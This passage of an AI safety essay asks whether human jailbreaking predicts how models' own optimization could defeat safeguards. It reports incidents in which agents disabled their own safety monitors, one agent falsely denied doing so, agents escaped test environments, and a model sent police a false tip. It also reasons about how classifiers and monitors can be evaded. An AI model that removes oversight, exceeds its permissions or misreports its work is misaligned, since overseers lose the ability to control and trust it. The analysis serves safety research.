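The incidents are better evidence about whether models keep to limits that nobody enforces. UK AISI had not thought it clearly necessary to tell an alignment-trained model not to deceive outsiders, and the test showed that this was a mistake. AISI has since investigated how alignment failures contributed to the incidents, but it also insists that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves (AISI, 2026).

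In some cases there was no safeguard to defeat. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it used a form to send the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Nothing blocked the submission, and there is no sign that the model was looking for a way around safeguards.

### Monitors removed during ordinary work

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases unrelated to cyber tests. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that a GPT-6.1 Sol agent switched off alerts to the company's security team on 3 October while repairing a testing system. Staff had earlier told it not to send messages on the workplace chat app. In the other case, a GPT-6 Astra agent deleted its own monitor when it brought in code from a different project, and later denied this to the user.

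These monitors were in place and the jobs were routine, so the cases avoid the main weaknesses of the summer's evidence. But it is unclear whether the agents were trying to avoid oversight. Both considered whether to keep the monitoring and then treated ordinary coding instructions as permission to weaken it, according to ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). It seems more likely that they came across the safeguard while working than that they searched it for flaws. The false denial is more consistent with evasion, though an agent can also misreport its work by mistake. OpenAI says it has no "satisfying explanation" yet and is developing tests for a tendency to evade monitoring.

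One useful test would be to give agents the same jobs with either a monitor or an equally inconvenient component unrelated to oversight. Carelessness would be enough to explain the removals if agents removed both equally often, but not if they removed the monitor more often.

Nobody outside the companies can tell how common such cases are. Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, but calculating a rate would also require a consistent definition of an incident and the number of jobs that agents had run. OpenAI's public list had only 19 entries in October, most from May or June. The company discovered three of the four June cases it had just added only in August or September, so there may be few later entries only because it has not found the other cases yet.

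## Whether human attackers can stand in for a model's own optimization

Jailbreaks found by people support the third claim of the adversarial premise only if human attackers are a good proxy for a model's own optimization. The argument is that people keep finding flaws in safeguards, and a model's optimization is also a kind of search, so it would find flaws too.

MIRI goes further and treats today's failures in general as early signs that AI is very difficult to control. In one of its examples, which involves no attacker, xAI instructed its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and Grok went on to call itself "MechaHitler" and make antisemitic remarks. This is good evidence that developers can't reliably predict what an instruction will do, but it doesn't show whether a model would find a way past a working safeguard.

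### What the inference assumes

The step from human attackers to a model's own optimization needs four assumptions:

1. The safeguard in the model's way has flaws like the ones people have found.
2. Something rewards the model for getting past it.
3. The search has enough access, feedback and attempts to reach a flaw.
4. Failed attempts don't end the search.

A human jailbreaker usually meets the last three conditions, because he wants the answer, has a chat window and can keep trying until the developer bans him. Whether a model meets each of them is an open question, and the answers differ between a training process and a trained model pursuing a goal.

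| | Human jailbreaker | Training process | Model pursuing a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | A forbidden answer | A high score from the grader | Finishing a task or reaching another learned goal |
| Access | Usually only prompts and answers | The model's weights, and the grader's scores | Tools, files and networks, sometimes including the monitor's own code |
| Feedback | An answer, a refusal or a block | A score for each attempt | Whether each step worked, often with an error message |
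| Number of tries | Up to thousands, or far more with software | Possibly millions | As many as time allows, multiplied by the number of copies |
| Whether anyone notices failures | Often, if the developer monitors accounts | The system records them as ordinary training data | Only if someone monitors the agent and acts on alarms |
| Safeguard to defeat | Refusal training, classifiers and account monitoring | The grader, and any monitor that affects the score | Monitors, access controls and the model's own training to stay within its task |

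The safeguards in the last row overlap only partly. In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, Schneier (2023) warned that complex mathematical attacks make good academic papers, but that attackers will probably get into most machine-learning systems through insecure software. Someone typing into a chatbot can rarely do this, but an agent with tools can. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment through ordinary software flaws. An agent may therefore be able to bypass a classifier, however long people take to talk their way past it.

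### The case for the proxy

A human attacker, a training process and an agent pursuing a goal can all exploit the gap between what a safeguard measures and what it should prevent. Suppose the publisher of a mystery novel has a filter that blocks any chatbot answer containing the murderer's name. A reader gets around it by asking for the murderer's initials. The publisher then trains the chatbot on customers' ratings, with a penalty whenever the filter blocks an answer. Customers enjoy hints about the ending, so training favours answers that describe the murderer without naming him. Finally, the publisher tells an agent to advertise the book, and the agent finds that a picture of the murderer's house attracts more buyers and passes the filter. Only the reader wanted to expose the secret, but it got out in all three cases because the filter checks only for the name.

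Gleave and McLean (2023), in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, apply this idea to models that supervise other models. Many plans for safe AI use a helper model to train or check the main one. Gleave and McLean expect the helper to have exploitable weaknesses, since it is a machine-learning system too. They worry more about a weak helper than about a main model that outsiders can fool, because a main model with good aims isn't necessarily dangerous when it can be exploited, while a weak helper can give the main model bad aims.

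They rated several training and checking methods by whether the main model could exploit its helper and whether it would have an incentive to. They describe the ratings as subjective.

| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from a learned grader, as in RLHF | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which models help people judge work that is hard to check | Medium | High | High |
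| Imitation of example answers | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Amplification, in which a model puts parts of a hard question to copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools for testing or inspecting the main model | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Incentive matters most in judging whether human attackers can stand in for a model's own optimization. Human jailbreakers already want to defeat the safeguards, whereas a model's incentive to do so depends on how its developer trains it. Human attacks are therefore a better guide to what will happen under reinforcement learning than under imitation, where the main model gains little by fooling anyone. Even a tool used only to test models can come under some pressure, because a developer who keeps changing the training settings until the test gives a good result may end up selecting a model whose problems the test misses.

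People can correct a grader while training continues, but Gleave and McLean warn that the main model may learn to exploit the grader faster than people can correct it. The growth of cheating in OpenAI's training runs fits this part of their argument well.

Their most striking evidence comes from the board game Go. Researchers trained an attacking program with less than 14% of the computation used for KataGo, a superhuman Go program, and it beat KataGo 97% of the time. The attack also worked on two other Go programs. This is stronger evidence for the proxy than another jailbreak would be, because a training process found the flaw in a system built to withstand opponents. But because the researchers chose the program's target, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red, the result supports only the assumptions about flaws and ability, not the one about incentive.

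In March 2023, Gleave and McLean gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve the problem before AI transforms society, 45% that they would solve it afterwards and 35% that they never would. They counted it as solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if some flaws remained. Jailbreaks were much easier to find then than they are against the best safeguards today.

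### A classifier that withstands thousands of hours

In Anthropic's public challenge, participants found one clear universal jailbreak in about 3,700 recorded hours. A developer might build an equally strong classifier to watch its own AI agents and block unauthorized changes to the company's computers. If people again needed 3,700 hours to find a reliable way past it, how much would the developer learn about its agents?

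It depends on whether the classifier affects training. Suppose that an agent loses points whenever the classifier blocks one of its actions. At 114 attempts an hour, the pace in one of Anthropic's later bounties, people would have made about 420,000 attempts in 3,700 hours. A large training run might include ten million. The expected number of successes in training is

N × p × r

where N is the number of attempts in training, p is the chance that a human attempt succeeds, and r is how likely an attempt in training is to succeed compared with a human one. Here N is ten million and p is 1 in 420,000.

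| r | Expected successes in training | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | Almost 100% |
| 1/10 | 2.4 | 91% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.024 | 2% |

The developer can estimate p from the human test, but not r. There is good reason to expect r to be small. Someone who wants to fool the classifier can think about what its designers overlooked and invent a disguise. Training tries variations on what the agent already does, and most of those have nothing to do with the classifier.

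But training may also get much better feedback than a human attacker does. Suppose an action gets past the classifier only if it has five unusual features, and each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of getting any one of them right. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attempt succeeded needs 100,000 attempts on average, or nearly 900 hours at the bounty's pace. If the classifier's score improves with every correct feature, a search can keep each one it finds and needs only about 50 attempts, even working on one feature at a time.

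A developer who trains agents directly against the classifier's score could make the classifier far easier to beat than one would infer from the 3,700 hours. If the developer keeps the classifier out of training, an agent earns no reward for fooling it. Training might still produce behaviour that the classifier misses, but only by chance or because that behaviour helps with something else.

### The case against the proxy

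Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argued in a 2023 essay, *AI is easy to control*, that the risk of human extinction from AI is only about 1%. They also rejected jailbreaks as evidence that AI is hard to control, because a jailbreak is itself a way of controlling an AI, in which the model obeys its user instead of its developer. In a critical response, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Steven Byrnes finds the 1% estimate much too optimistic. A participant in the discussion of his response pointed out that a person carries out the jailbreak, not the AI.

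This is a strong objection to drawing conclusions about a model's aims. In the classifier example, people would need the same 3,700 hours whether the agent aimed to evade the classifier, aimed to obey it or had no aims. But the objection doesn't affect the assumption about shared flaws. If the classifier fails to recognise some kind of unauthorized change, it will miss it whether a person asked for the change or the agent made it while trying to finish a job.

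The objection is also weaker for agents than for chatbots, because an agent with a lasting goal can gain a lot by getting around restrictions that rule out the quickest way to reach that goal, while a chatbot answering one question gains little. Developers can retrain an agent whenever they catch it doing this, but that may select for agents that break the rules without getting caught.

Alex Turner, an AI researcher who writes as TurnTrout, accepts much of the proxy argument. He thinks that an agent designed to get the highest possible score from a grader has an incentive to find inputs that fool the grader, and he doubts that anyone will find a grading rule that can withstand this. But he blames the design, which sets the agent against the grader, and denies that the problem is intrinsic to alignment. He quotes a principle against running any computation that is trying to hurt us, even one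 that can't succeed.

In Turner's view, a model's values don't have to hold up in every possible situation. He gives the example of a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive towards his wife. If he knows this and cares about her, he will stay away from the house. Similarly, an agent that wanted to respect its limits would not go looking for gaps in the classifier, and might report one it found. Its developer would have much less reason to worry about the agent searching for gaps, however many hours human attackers needed to find one.

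Turner's argument describes the kind of agent developers should want, but developers still train agents with graders, and current agents don't reliably avoid trouble, as Claude Mythos 5 showed in the British test. The argument is therefore a better reason to change training than to trust current agents.

Pope and Belrose also point out that a developer can reset its model's memory and repeat an experiment as often as it likes, which it can't do with a criminal. If an agent tries to evade the classifier in one run out of 1,000, the developer should catch it about ten times in 10,000 test runs. Byrnes objected that a future AI that keeps learning on the job would soon differ from the one its developer had tested. Belrose replied that developers could let it learn during the experiments and see what happens. That would help unless the agent recognised the tests.

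The essay extends this optimism to superhuman AI by arguing that each generation of controllable models can help control the next. Another participant in the discussion agreed that this works if each generation makes sure the next is truly aligned. The plan may fail if the developer can only keep each generation from causing a catastrophe, since a model might behave well until its work became too hard for people to check. Gleave and McLean's weak helpers are a problem for this plan because one generation's mistakes can carry over to the next. If each of ten handovers had an independent 95% chance of going well, all ten would go well only about 60% of the time.

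### Monitoring and bans

*Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* (Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, Redwood Research, 2024) argues that a company could prevent catastrophic misuse even if its models remained fairly easy to jailbreak. For biology, the company would remove dangerous knowledge from its main model and offer a separate, more expensive one to customers who prove their identity, for example with a passport. Several different models would monitor this service, some seeing only part of each exchange, so that no single trick would easily fool them all. Experts would review the most suspicious exchanges, and the company would ban attackers and report them to the FBI.

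The plan works best if an attacker needs many answers. Greenblatt and Shlegeris consider a case in which a weapon takes 100 queries and the monitors catch each one with a probability of only 5%. The attacker's chance of finishing undetected is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%

If 200 people tried, there would still be about a 70% chance that at least one succeeded. Greenblatt and Shlegeris therefore propose that the company shut down the service or make it much more reliable if its models led to more than three open FBI investigations. They acknowledge that the plan would be weaker if a few very good answers were enough.

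The plan explicitly sets aside misaligned models, on the expectation that they will need mostly separate solutions. Some of its conditions would be easier to meet if the searcher were a model rather than a human. Suppose 200 copies of an agent each take the same prohibited kind of action, with the same 5% chance of detection. The chance that the monitors miss all 200 is about 0.004%. Since the copies share the same weights, one alarm is a warning about all of them, and the developer can stop every copy at once, which it couldn't do with 200 unrelated human attackers. But somebody has to act on the alarm, and OpenAI's staff let an earlier test continue after an alarm in June.

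Other conditions are harder to meet. The 0.6% figure assumes that each query has an independent chance of detection. If the monitors always catch 5% of the possible methods and never catch the rest, an agent that uses one method for all 100 steps has a 95% chance of escaping notice. Training can make this worse by reinforcing the methods that the monitors miss. The number of steps also may not help if an agent turns off its monitor in the first one, because the other 99 will then be unmonitored.

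A ban also works differently on a model. The company can close a customer's account without the customer's cooperation, but a message telling an agent to stop works only if the agent obeys. Li, Feng and Sun (2026) argue that an agent trained to behave well may still fail to obey such commands during a long task, or when its instructions conflict. They want developers to make controllability a separate goal, so that people can reliably interrupt, override, redirect and constrain an agent while it is running. Theirs is a position paper, so it isn't evidence of how often agents would disobey. The risk is smaller if the developer can cut off the agent's access to its computer and passwords without its cooperation.

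An agent in everyday use that needed 420,000 attempts to get past the 3,700-hour classifier would set off so many alarms that a competent developer would stop it long before it succeeded. During training, nobody bans the agent for failing, and it can learn from every blocked attempt. The classifier could therefore work well against an agent that starts looking for a way past it after release, but poorly against one that has already practised against it.

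### When human effort misleads

How easily people can jailbreak a model overstates the risk from its own optimization when the model has no use for what the safeguard blocks. People might need only ten minutes to get an insulting poem out of a model that books flights, but insulting poems don't help it book flights. Neither do the answers to many questions about weapons. The ease of jailbreaking also overstates the risk when the attack depends on a strange prompt that the model would never encounter in its work, or when the developer is ready to stop every copy at the first alarm.

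Tests with human attackers underestimate the risk when the safeguard helps determine the model's reward in training, especially if partial success raises the score. They also underestimate it when an agent can share what it learns with thousands of copies of itself, since people share what they learn only slowly, or when the agent can bypass the safeguard through a flaw in ordinary software. A monitor made from the same model as the agent may also be weaker against the agent than against people. Gleave and McLean rated a model's ability to exploit copies of itself as high because it may have a lot of information about its own weaknesses.

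Developers could test how well human attackers predict the effects of training by having people attack a monitor, training agents against the same monitor in a sealed environment, and comparing the flaws each group exploited. Suppose people found 40 kinds of flaw and the trained agents exploited ten, eight of which people had also found. Human testers would then have given good warning of what training would exploit, although most of the flaws they found would not have come up in training. If people had found only one of the ten, paying for another thousand hours of human attacks would do little to protect the monitor from training.
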